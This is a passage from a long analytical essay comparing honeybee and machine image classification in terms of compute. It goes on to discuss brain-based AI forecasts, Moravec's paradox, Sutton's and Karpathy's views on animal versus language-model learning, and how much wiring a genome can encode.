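2. A much simpler program takes the features of the few labelled examples and finds the boundaries that best separate the categories.
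3. The network computes the features of a new image, and the boundaries determine its category.

Only the first step needs long training. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 60,000 practice tasks, each with five categories, so that boundaries drawn from the labelled examples would also work for other images in the same task. They then tested the system on categories that had not appeared in training.

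Shor used a test called CIFAR-FS, which consists of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in a hundred categories. Given one labelled image from each of five new categories, the classifier was right 72.8% of the time, where chance is 20%. The bees scored 60%, but with four options instead of five. To convert their score, Shor imagined a separate yes-or-no detector for each category, with the same error rate however many categories there are. He concluded that 60% with four options corresponds to about 55% with five.

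So the classifier was more accurate than the bees, although Shor suspected that the bees had the harder images, since the two kinds of flower looked very much alike. Shor chose the classifier from a list consulted in December 2020, where scores ranged up to about 90%. It was the least accurate model on the list, but its accuracy was closest to the bees', so the comparison would mostly be about computing power. The model is now outdated, and its score doesn't show what machine vision can do today.

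### Counting the operations

Nerve cells do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so a bee has no FLOP/s in the literal sense. Shor asked instead how much computing it would take to simulate a bee's brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The method came from a 2020 report on the human brain by Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, and it splits the work in two. A simulation has to pass signals across synapses, and it has to determine when each neuron fires:

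brain compute = synapses × firing rate × FLOP per firing + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

With a billion synapses, 0.3 signals a second at each and 10 FLOP per signal, the first part comes to

10^9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

With a million neurons and 10^4 FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions, the second part comes to

10^6 × 10^4 = 10^10 FLOP/s.

The total is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, about thirteen times the figure from Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Shor assumed that the task uses mainly the mushroom bodies, the memory structures that hold about a third of a bee's neurons, which reduces the total to about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. A visit to the maze took at most about 30 seconds, and Shor guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that the bee spent five of them on the choice. This gives an estimate of 2 × 10^10 FLOP for the bee to classify an image.

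Only the neuron and synapse counts come from bees. The other values are Carlsmith's for human neurons, and his ranges are wide: 0.1 to 1 signal a second at each synapse, 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron. The bee needs about 3 × 10^8 FLOP per image if all these values are at the bottom of their ranges, and about 2 × 10^12, several thousand times more, if all are at the top.

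Computers are easier to measure than bees, but Shor did not count the classifier's operations directly either. The starting point was a well-known network with 18 layers, ResNet-18, which needs about 5 × 10^8 FLOP for an image of 112 by 112 pixels. The network that Lee and colleagues used has 12 layers and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. If computing rises in proportion to layers and pixels, it should need

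5 × 10^8 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10^7 FLOP.

(The formula in the post has 122 in place of 112, which gives 2.3 × 10^7, but the difference hardly matters.) The bee's figure is about 700 times the classifier's, or roughly three orders of magnitude, which was Shor's central estimate of how much more computation bees use for this task.

That ratio is probably much too high. Shor wrote that a count from the published description of the network would be more accurate, but did not know how to do it. The count is not difficult. Lee and colleagues built the network from four blocks of three layers each, and the image shrinks by half in each direction after every block. Each layer slides a set of three-by-three filters over the image, which takes

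9 × input channels × filters × pixels

multiplications, each followed by an addition. The channels are the versions of the image that the previous layer produced, one for each of its filters, and the photograph itself has three, for red, green and blue. Each layer in the first block has 64 filters, and the number rises to 640 in the last.

| Block | Image size | Filters per layer | Multiply-adds, in millions |
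|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 |

The sum is about 5.1 × 10^8, nearly twenty times Shor's estimate. The rule of proportion failed because the two networks differ in more than depth and image size. ResNet-18 shrinks the image before its first block, while this network processes it at full size and then uses more filters. With the corrected figure, the bee needs about 40 times as much computing as the classifier. (This counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, as the figure for ResNet-18 apparently does. Counting them separately would bring the ratio down to about 20.)

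The factor of 40 may overstate the classifier's advantage, because it covers only one new image, after the classifier has already processed the labelled examples. A bee has to look at a sample and four other images on every visit, because the experimenters keep changing them. Processing five images would take the classifier about 2.6 × 10^9 operations, which would reduce the bee's disadvantage to a factor of about eight. The classifier also needs further computing to find the boundaries between categories, and according to Lee and colleagues this takes about as long as computing the features.

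### From a bee to a date

Shor used the ratio to make a forecast, calling the method very naive. If bees need a thousand times as much computing power as a machine for the same performance, then perhaps humans do too, and a transformative model would need a thousandth as much as a human brain. Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, so the model would need between 10^10 and 10^14. Cotra's central estimate for the model had been 10^16.

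When Shor put the lower requirement into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor did not recommend accepting that date and tentatively suggested 2045, because a factor of a thousand is not much larger than the factor of a hundred that Carlsmith allowed for uncertainty in his own brain estimates, and because there were many other doubts.

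Shor also took the result as modest support for Cotra's method. If the bee and the classifier had differed by a factor of a million or more, nobody should have trusted forecasts based on brains, but the difference was smaller. If the lower ratio is right and the two are within a factor of 40, Cotra's claim that they are roughly equal looks better than Shor thought, and there is less reason to expect a transformative model to need much less computing power than a brain.

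### One task and a whole repertoire

The most serious objection to the comparison is that the classifier can only classify images, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Shor's post that we should expect a model trained for one job to beat an animal that evolved to do many. A bee may also be able to classify kinds of image, such as stylised drawings, that would confuse the model. Shah thought a bee might recognise the right image 90% of the time but go to the right tube only 60% of the time because it sometimes wants to do something else.

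A transformative model might also be narrower than a human, and to that extent the comparison would still apply. Shah expected this gap to be much smaller than the one between a bee and an image classifier, and roughly guessed that the ratio should be divided by about 50 to correct for the difference. With Shor's ratio of 1,000, a transformative model would then need a twentieth of the computing power of a human brain, which Shah thought would bring the forecast to about 2045. If the ratio is 40 instead, the same correction leaves the machine with no advantage.

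A third of the brain is a lot for one task, so another way to handle the problem is to count only the part of the bee's brain that does the classifying. Carlsmith had guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex to classify images. If the same shares hold for a bee's mushroom bodies, the bee needs between 6 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^9 FLOP per image. Shor wrote that even with Carlsmith's lowest estimates, the bee was about ten times less efficient than the machine, but that result depended partly on the low figure for the classifier. If the machine needs 5.1 × 10^8 FLOP per image, the bee might need anywhere from an eighth as much computing to four times as much.

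Some biological evidence suggests the share is small. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* (2017) describes two simple models based on recordings of bees' visual neurons and the anatomy of their mushroom bodies. Neither model was tuned to a particular visual task, and the study presents them as evidence that simple feature detectors can support complex generalisation. If a few such detectors are enough, most of a bee's brain is not involved in the task. But the study was about patterns in general, not the photographs in Zhang's maze, so it can't tell us how large the share is.

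### Training, eyesight and examples

All these figures leave out training. One commenter on Shor's post objected that machine learning uses most of its resources there, and that counting them might bring the machine's total closer to the bee's. Each of the 60,000 practice tasks contained at least 35 images, so the network processed at least 2 million images in training. Learning from an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, because the program has to work backwards through the network to adjust it. By this rough estimate, training took about 3 × 10^15 operations. A bee's whole brain, at 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, performs about as many in three days, which is roughly how long the bees had been in the experiment when testing began.

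The agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain the bee's figure is. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which did much of the bee's learning in advance. Still, the machine's 1,000-fold advantage in running compute does not carry over to training.

Poor eyesight might explain why the bees did not score higher. Shor estimated that each eye takes in about 100 by 100 pixels and that, from the second chamber, each image on the far wall would cover only about 20 by 20. The bees were no better at finding an identical image than at finding one of the same category, which fits this explanation. Shrinking the classifier's images from 32 to 20 pixels across would cut its computing by a factor of about 2.6, which is minor here. It would probably also reduce accuracy, but nobody has measured by how much.

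The estimate assumes that the bees chose from a distance. In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025), bumblebees apparently chose after looking closely. In nearly nine cases out of ten, they first flew to the lower part of a pattern and scanned it close up, then either landed or went to look at another. In Zhang's maze, too, a bee could have flown up to several images before it landed on a tube. If so, it saw them in more detail than Shor supposed, and poor eyesight is a less convincing explanation for the 60%.

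Scanning also makes it less certain that the bee and the classifier were doing the same task. The classifier receives every pixel at once, whereas honeybees can make a problem easier by how they fly past the parts of an image. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) found this for "above" and "below" in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*. A bee that checks the lower half of a picture for greenery has solved a smaller problem than the experimenters intended, and it needs less computing to do so.

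The bee is clearly more sample-efficient if one counts every image the network saw in training. Eighty visits with five images each make 400 viewings, while the network saw more than 2 million images, about 5,000 times as many. But the bee started with working eyes and a good deal of inherited knowledge, while the network had to learn to see. Shor also suspected that the bees needed so many visits to understand the task rather than to learn the categories.

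The difference nearly disappears if the count includes only examples seen after the classifier has been trained. The classifier then needs one labelled image of each new category, and the bee needs roughly the same. But the classifier can't learn another kind of task, such as following a smell or finding its way out of the maze. Shor thought that a bee's learning during its life was more like the way GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, picks up a task from examples in its input, and suggested comparing bees with models of that sort instead.

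### Whether to trust another claim of insect-level machines

Soon after Shor's post appeared, two people argued online about how much the history of such claims should matter. One thought that many people had brought their forecasts forward too much when they heard, in the late 2010s, that AI had reached the level of insects. Moravec, Brooks and Bostrom had all formed a similar impression of much weaker machines. If clever people could think that the AI of the 1970s or 1980s matched insects, then the same impression of AI in the 2010s is poor evidence that it had reached that level.

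The person who replied doubted that the earlier remarks were serious enough to count. Bostrom's looked like a quip, since he offered no evidence and moved straight on. "Insect-level" may often have been a punchy way to say "pretty dumb". Bostrom's broader point, that AI had disappointed people because its computers were too small, had held up rather well. Moravec might have meant only particular behaviours, such as flying towards a light.

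The sceptic accepted some of this but pointed out that Brooks had meant his comparison very seriously. The two more or less agreed that the old cases give more reason to distrust loose analogies than careful comparisons such as Shor's. The person who replied then admitted that their own belief that insects and simulated robots are roughly equal came mainly from "very fuzzy" comparisons of how the two move. They knew insect behaviour only from videos and some reading, and thought it fair to group their own judgement with Brooks's.

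Three old cases are not many, and they are not independent, because Bostrom had read Moravec. The person defending the modern claim raised a more damaging problem as an afterthought. They thought somebody could plausibly have written a post like Shor's in the 1990s and concluded that computer vision had already reached the level of bees, because the comparison is so hard to make and the bees' score is so unimpressive. If machines might have passed the test at any time in three decades, it can't show that they caught up with bees just when their hardware did.

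### From the insect to the human

Even if a machine and a bee need about the same computing power for the same performance, concluding that machines will match humans once they have a human's computing power requires another assumption, that computing power was the bottleneck at the insect's level and will be at the human level. If the bottleneck was something else, such as training methods or data, then machines matched the insect when that improved, and we can't infer from the date what more hardware will do.

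In Shor's own example, the computing power needed to run the classifier does not seem to have been the bottleneck. The computer that steered the Navlab in the 1990s ran at about 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS). At one operation per instruction, it would need about five seconds to run the network that Lee and colleagues trained on one image, the same time Shor allowed the bee. Training the network would have taken only about a year. In practice the computer would have been slower, because such machines had little memory and took several instructions for each multiplication, but hardware able to run the classifier existed about two decades before the classifier did. The main things missing were knowledge of how to build and train such networks and large collections of labelled photographs.

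A defender of the argument can answer that researchers acquired this knowledge only because computing became cheap enough for them to try thousands of networks. That is plausible and close to what Moravec said in 1978. But progress would then depend on the total computing available for research, and there is no particular reason to expect that total to reach the necessary level when a single machine equals a brain.

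The same assumption is harder to check at the human level, because no machine has reached it. Another commenter on Shor's post complained that Cotra's method assumes, without plainly saying so, that somebody will know the right algorithm before the hardware is available. McCarthy made much the same objection to Moravec in 1976. The ratio between brain and machine would also have to stay the same from a million neurons to 86 billion, and from choosing among four pictures to doing a scientist's job, which one measurement at the honeybee level can't establish.

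### How the brain-based forecasts have fared

Progress since 2020 has supported the idea that computing power matters, but Cotra's date now looks too late. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). "Bio anchors" is the usual name for her method, which estimates the computing power AI needs from the amounts that brains and evolution used. Alexander says AI has improved since 2020 largely because companies built giant data centres, as her model implied, but he no longer finds a median in the 2050s plausible. He says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect present methods to fail. Cotra herself had moved her date to 2040 by 2022.

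The model estimates how much training compute a transformative system would need, and then how quickly available compute will reach that amount. Available compute grows as companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation, so "effective compute" grows faster than the hardware. Alexander cites John Crox, who in 2025 compared the forecast with data from Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. The forecast had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

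Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computing needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slightly slower progress, because narrow tasks with clear scores are easier to optimise. Alexander writes that later research found she should have assumed faster progress instead, since algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found the obvious savings. This is also a reason for caution about Shor's result, which applies a ratio from a small image task to a system that could transform the world.

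Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, and got a forecast of 2030. Alexander thinks the approach did fairly well apart from one badly wrong number. He also notes that the date barely changes if one drops all of Cotra's estimates of the required computing, including the one based on evolution, except the one based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. However, the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

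*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the method was unsound. It accepts chaining rough guesses when each is off by a factor of two, as in estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, but argues that this fails when nobody understands the thing being guessed, and that averaging several such guesses only hides the failure. The reply sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had rejected Cotra's approach at the time. He doubted that we can learn from brains how much computing AI needs, and he expected new methods to make such calculations obsolete. The reply argues that one such change has already happened, because models are now allowed to compute for longer before they answer. Alexander thinks that change is too small to qualify, and says that no shift of the sort Yudkowsky predicted had happened by 2026.

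David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a weakness that bears more directly on the bee comparison. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), Cotra had estimated that machines were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they were poor evidence of how good machine learning was in 2020. Shor's comparison did use a trained network, but it too would be a poor measure of machine learning at a particular date if vision programs of the 1990s would also have passed.

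The record so far mostly tests the half of the model that deals with growth. Nobody can check the requirement based on the human brain until a transformative system exists and its training compute is known. The corrected forecast of 2030 agrees with what many people now expect, but they could be wrong, and other requirements would have given similar dates. Effective compute that grows 10.7 times a year increases a thousandfold in about three years, so as long as that pace lasts, Shor's full factor of 1,000 would move the date by only about three years.

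## What the order of evolution suggests about easy and hard abilities

Some people judge how far insects are along the path to general intelligence by when they evolved, rather than by the power of their nervous systems, as the compute-matching argument does. Animals could see and move hundreds of millions of years before any of them could talk, and some roboticists have concluded that seeing and moving must be the hard part of intelligence. If they are right, researchers who built a machine with all of an insect's abilities would have done most of the difficult work. Researchers who built a machine that can write an essay but can't land on a flower would have skipped that work and might still have to do it.

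### The argument from dates

Brooks used this argument to explain why he modelled his robots on insects. He set it out in *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1987, and again in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. Humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago, writing less than 5,000 years ago, and expert knowledge in the last few hundred years. Palaeontologists would now change several of these dates, but the order is about right. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

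The 1987 paper also has a story about researchers from the 1890s who want to build a flying machine. They travel by time machine to spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747, then go home and copy the seats and windows. Brooks thought AI researchers who started with reasoning were making the same mistake.

Moravec had reasoned similarly in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). He observed that nearly all the natural systems with anything like the abilities AI researchers wanted are large animals that move about. He took this as a reason to think that roving robots were on the direct path to human equivalence.

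Much later he turned the idea into a forecast. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, dated the first animals with nervous systems to about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's to about 200 million years after that. Robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years, which is 10 million years of evolution for each year of engineering. The rest of the way to humans would then take

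350 million years ÷ 10 million per year = 35 years,

so robots would reach human level around 2038. Moravec made this conditional on accepting that evolutionary time "roughly estimates engineering difficulty". At the same rate, engineers would need only three months to cover everything since the first humans. He also thought that by 2020 there might be robots with a lizard's brain power that people could program for almost any simple chore. None had arrived by then, which counts against his rate, though not necessarily against the order.

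### How far along the insect is

Insects come late in Brooks's timeline only because he starts it with the first cells. On that timeline, 87% of the time up to today had passed when insects appeared. If the timeline starts with the first nervous systems, 550 million years ago, the figure is only 18%. There were no animals for most of the first three billion years, so the length of that period isn't evidence of how hard it is to evolve the kind of perception and movement that a robot needs.

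Our ancestors did not go through an insect stage. The last common ancestor of bees and people was probably a small sea creature that lived more than 550 million years ago, and both lines have been evolving ever since. Bees' skill with flowers can't be older than flowers, which became common a little over 100 million years ago, so bees have some abilities that evolved after the first mammals.

It is harder to dispute that, in our own lineage, language and deliberate reasoning evolved within the last few million years at most, after several hundred million years of seeing and moving. The argument then depends on whether the length of that gap is a measure of how difficult the abilities are.

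### Why a late ability need not be an easy one

Even for a single ability, the date it evolved is a poor measure of difficulty. Insects have flown for more than 300 million years, and bats for only about 50 million. If older abilities were harder, flight would count as a hard ability in insects and an easy one in mammals. An ability may evolve late because no animal had a suitable body, because other animals already occupied the niche, or because its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. A large brain, for example, uses a lot of energy, and language is of little use to an animal if no others understand it.

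An old ability may also have evolved quickly. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a lens in under 400,000 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than half a million years. They left out the nervous tissue that processes the image, so this isn't an estimate for vision as a whole. But it does suggest that the age of eyes, 500 million years or more, mostly reflects how long they have been useful rather than how long they took to evolve.

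The number of times an ability evolved independently is arguably a better guide to its difficulty than the date it first appeared. Eyes evolved dozens of times and flight at least four times (in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats), while full language, as far as anyone knows, evolved once. By this measure language is the hard part, which is the opposite of what Brooks concluded. This measure is also imperfect, since an ability can be rare because few animals would benefit from it.

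Even if language evolved quickly, it evolved in apes that could already see, handle objects and live in groups. Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* describes how much newer abilities borrow from older ones. People recognise written symbols in the way their ancestors recognised berries and mushrooms, and they use pencils as their ancestors used hunting sticks. If so, the short time since the first humans at best measures how hard it is to add language to an ape. A machine lacks these older abilities, which could make language harder for it, but it also doesn't have to do arithmetic with a brain that evolved for other tasks.

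In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), McCarthy objected to this kind of reasoning. He called it fallacious to argue for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them, because evolution can't reach every possible design. Neural networks have since done very well, but his point about evolution still holds. Every ancestor of a talking animal had to feed itself and escape from predators to leave descendants. A chess program doesn't have to do either, because people supply its power. Evolution could therefore have produced survival skills before reasoning even if reasoning were much easier to build.

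Brooks also considered that symbols might have been the key invention, since so much happened so soon after they appeared. If so, AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He rejected this reading because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots that reacted directly to their sensors. That was reasonable evidence about the robots of 1990, but the evolutionary dates themselves fit either reading.

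Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), proposed that AI researchers work in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. An agent there has to cope with surroundings its designer did not invent, but the experiments are cheap and researchers don't have to get wheels and cameras working first. Etzioni argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI. Many of today's language models work in such environments, so he was at least right that useful research could start there.

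### Moravec's paradox as an argument

Moravec's explanation of his paradox depends on a different assumption from Brooks's argument, though the two are often treated as the same. In 1991 Moravec pointed out that our ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of our brains had become very efficient at both. Rational thinking, as in chess, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we didn't notice that we are not very good at it because until recently we had no competition. Brooks argued that perception took a long time to evolve because it is hard. Moravec argued that people have become extremely good at it, so a machine has to meet a very high standard to match them, while the standard for arithmetic is low.

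People are poor at arithmetic compared with computers. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, during a few months of testing, engineers had a new computer calculate more than a billion digits. By then Carnegie Mellon had two computers that could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

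This version survives most of the objections to Brooks. Even if eyes evolved quickly, animals have had a very long time since to get better at using them. The same is true of insects.

The paradox has a mixed record of predicting which tasks will be hard for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives an example that fits. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but programs did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. However, language evolved much more recently than vision, so by the same reasoning programs should have become good at conversation before they could mark out the cats. They became good at it several years later. Moravec could answer that conversation requires common sense, which he grouped with perception. That is fair, but most interesting tasks mix old abilities with new ones, so knowing when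 the abilities evolved gives little idea of which tasks will be hard. Erdil's own claim is weaker than the paradox, which says that hard and easy are reversed. He says that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, that it reflects what AI researchers think worth working on, and that the evolutionary explanation is "highly dubious". The choice of tasks could create the paradox's pattern. People rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night, and few researchers spend long on tasks that look hopeless for both. If most of the tasks people discuss are easy for one and hard for the other, difficulty for people and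 difficulty for machines will seem to be opposites. Moravec may still be right about arithmetic and robot arms, but a proper test of the paradox would need tasks chosen without knowing how machines did on them.

### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, holds a view much like Brooks's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language a small veneer on the surface.

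Sutton argues less from dates than from how animals learn. A squirrel tries something, finds out what happens, and changes its behaviour to get more nuts, without anyone showing it the right answer. A language model learns from examples of what people have written, and Sutton thinks this leaves it without two essential things, a goal and a way to learn from experience. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. A language model can also guess how a user will reply, but if the guess is wrong, its weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) stay the same.

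Patel disagreed that the models lack goals. Engineers now train them with rewards to solve difficult mathematics problems, and one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton allowed that such a system has the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of a step in a proof, while it has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. So Sutton's complaint about goals applies to a network that has only learned to predict text, but much less to one that has also been trained by reinforcement learning.

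Patel also thought that to understand how people go to the moon or make semiconductors, Sutton should study what makes people different from squirrels, which do neither. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. Young hunters have to imitate their elders, and each generation adds small improvements. Sutton agreed with this account but called it a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which we share with other animals.

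He also said that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. The bumblebees that learned to open a puzzle box from demonstrators cast doubt on this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), another podcast interview, Sutton made the narrower claim that nobody tells an animal how to twitch its muscles, which fits the bees better. A child who hears the word "Paris" still has to find out which mouth movements produce the sound. Likewise, a bee that watches another bee push a tab learns that the tab is worth pushing, but still has to work out how to push it.

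Patel mainly disagreed with Sutton about where to start. He agreed that machines will need to learn from experience, and expected most future computing to go into it, but saw no reason why a language model could not be the starting point. Sutton answered that this should work in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers who start with human knowledge become attached to it. He cited Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess entirely by playing against itself and was stronger than the same company's AlphaGo, which had started with games between people. That supports Sutton on which method won in the end, but AlphaGo had already beaten the best human players, so starting with human games had also worked.

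By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing scientific breakthrough, and put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That is more than a veneer, though it is hard to say what a quarter of intelligence would be or how to measure it. He still thought that people differ from other animals only in degree, and cited squirrels' ability to get into any bird feeder as evidence that they think abstractly. When a host objected that building a rocket requires people to imagine something that has never happened, Sutton agreed that an intelligent machine must be able to plan and imagine.

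Even if Sutton is right about squirrels, he may not be right about insects. Squirrels are mammals, and their line separated from ours perhaps 90 million years ago, when mammals already had the same basic brain plan that people have now. Understanding a bee would probably get us less of the way to human intelligence than understanding a squirrel would.

### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, answered Sutton in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*, which *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates to 1 October 2025. He thought Sutton's criticism had some merit, but that animals were the wrong comparison for the machines people are building. He repeated this in an interview with Patel later that month. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026), his example was a newborn zebra, which can walk almost at once. It has had no time to learn this by trial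 and error, so much of the skill must already be in its brain at birth. An animal that learns from experience therefore starts with abilities that evolved over a long time, which a network with random weights lacks.

Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train networks on text from the internet. Karpathy sees pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict text, as a rough substitute for evolution. It gives the network a reasonable starting point for reinforcement learning. In his essay, as reposted by MarketNews, he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He agreed with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn this way, and thought language models still lacked several ideas from animal intelligence that were worth adapting.

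The result is a different kind of mind, which learned by mimicking what people wrote. Karpathy called such minds ghosts and thought they may be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds. An aeroplane flies faster than any bird and carries far more, but it can't land on a twig or find its own food. On this view, it wouldn't be surprising if a language model wrote good programs but lacked abilities that every squirrel has, and the lack wouldn't show that the model was a failed attempt at an animal mind.

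Patel raised a good objection to comparing pretraining with evolution. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that evolution has to fit everything an animal inherits into about three gigabytes of DNA. That is too little to hold much knowledge, so evolution must have found something closer to a method of learning, whereas pretraining fills a network with knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the compression is miraculous and that DNA includes methods of learning. But he said that the aim is to make something useful, not to build animals, and that ghosts are what engineers know how to make.

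### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had worked through this problem in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). To write out the wiring of a brain as a list, one has to name the target of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of N takes log₂ N bits, so

bits for the list = synapses × log₂(neurons).

DNA has four letters, so each letter holds 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is 750 megabytes. Patel's three gigabytes would be right if each letter took up a byte. The same calculation for the two insects uses the brain sizes given earlier and rough figures for their genomes.

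| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the wiring | Bits in the genome | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 9 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^8 | 2 times |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 1 billion | 2 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^8 | 40 times |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^9 | 6 million times |

Zador assumed ten times fewer synapses for the human brain and got a roughly 600,000-fold shortfall, but the conclusion is the same. The genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections, let alone their strengths, even if it encoded nothing else, so it must contain rules for growing them. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a million cells as easily as a hundred.

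The argument is much weaker for a fruit fly. Many of its synapses join the same pairs of neurons, so a list that grouped them by pair would be shorter than the one in the table and might fit in the genome. Flies probably still grow by rules, since the genome must also encode the rest of the body and some of the wiring repeats. Each eye, for example, has about 750 facets with nearly the same circuit behind each one. But a fly could inherit a much larger share of its wiring in detail than a person could. This is consistent with how much insects can do without practice, though it doesn't show that flies do inherit their wiring in detail.

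Inherited rules can produce finished skills as well as methods of learning. Zador mentions colts that walk within hours and spiders that are ready to hunt from birth. An animal can't inherit a mass of unrelated details, such as a bee's local landmarks. Zador thinks animals owe most of their behaviour to the genome, and that the wiring they start with also lets them learn so fast.

In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then used the compressed version as a sort of genome to generate new networks. Before any training, some of the new networks did nearly as well as the fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compression also helped them learn new tasks. So a small genome can carry real ability, at least for the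 modest tasks in that study.

So Karpathy and Patel are both partly right. Karpathy described evolution as encoding our brains' weights in DNA. That can't be literally true of people, but the zebra does inherit a skill and not only a way to acquire one. Patel is right that pretraining is a different process, because it doesn't have to compress what it learns into something as small as a genome. A language model keeps all its weights, so it can store facts that a genome would have no room for.

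Genetics offers some support for Sutton, too. People and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, and a list of those differences with their positions would take up roughly 40 megabytes. Most of them probably have little effect. Whatever people inherit that lets them learn language is therefore probably a short addition to an ape's genome. Even a short addition may be very hard to evolve, though, and this one has not appeared in chimpanzees.

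### Whether machines must follow the same order

Machines evidently don't have to acquire abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Language models wrote fluent prose while robots were still far less agile than squirrels, and Sutton himself told Patel that he had not expected neural networks to be so good at language. Brooks was wrong to think that researchers had to master the abilities that evolved early before they could get far with those that evolved late.

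The models could do this because they learned from text, which didn't exist until animals with language wrote it. The people who wrote it could also see, walk and pick things up. A model that learns from their writing gets some of the results of those abilities, such as the knowledge that a cup falls if you let go of it, without having the abilities. The history of life can't show whether that is a sound basis for general intelligence, because no animal ever developed this way.

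The missing-insect objection assumes that machines must match insects before they can get much further. Machines learned to use language without matching insects first, which weakens the objection.

The early abilities may still be hard to add to a machine that already has language. Language evolved in animals that could already move, and there is no case of the reverse. People have also written down very little about how they control their muscles. A library contains plenty of advice on riding a bicycle, but no record of the signals that went to a rider's leg muscles. A machine that needs the equivalent for its own motors will have to get it from somewhere other than text.

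## What evolution's search suggests about cost

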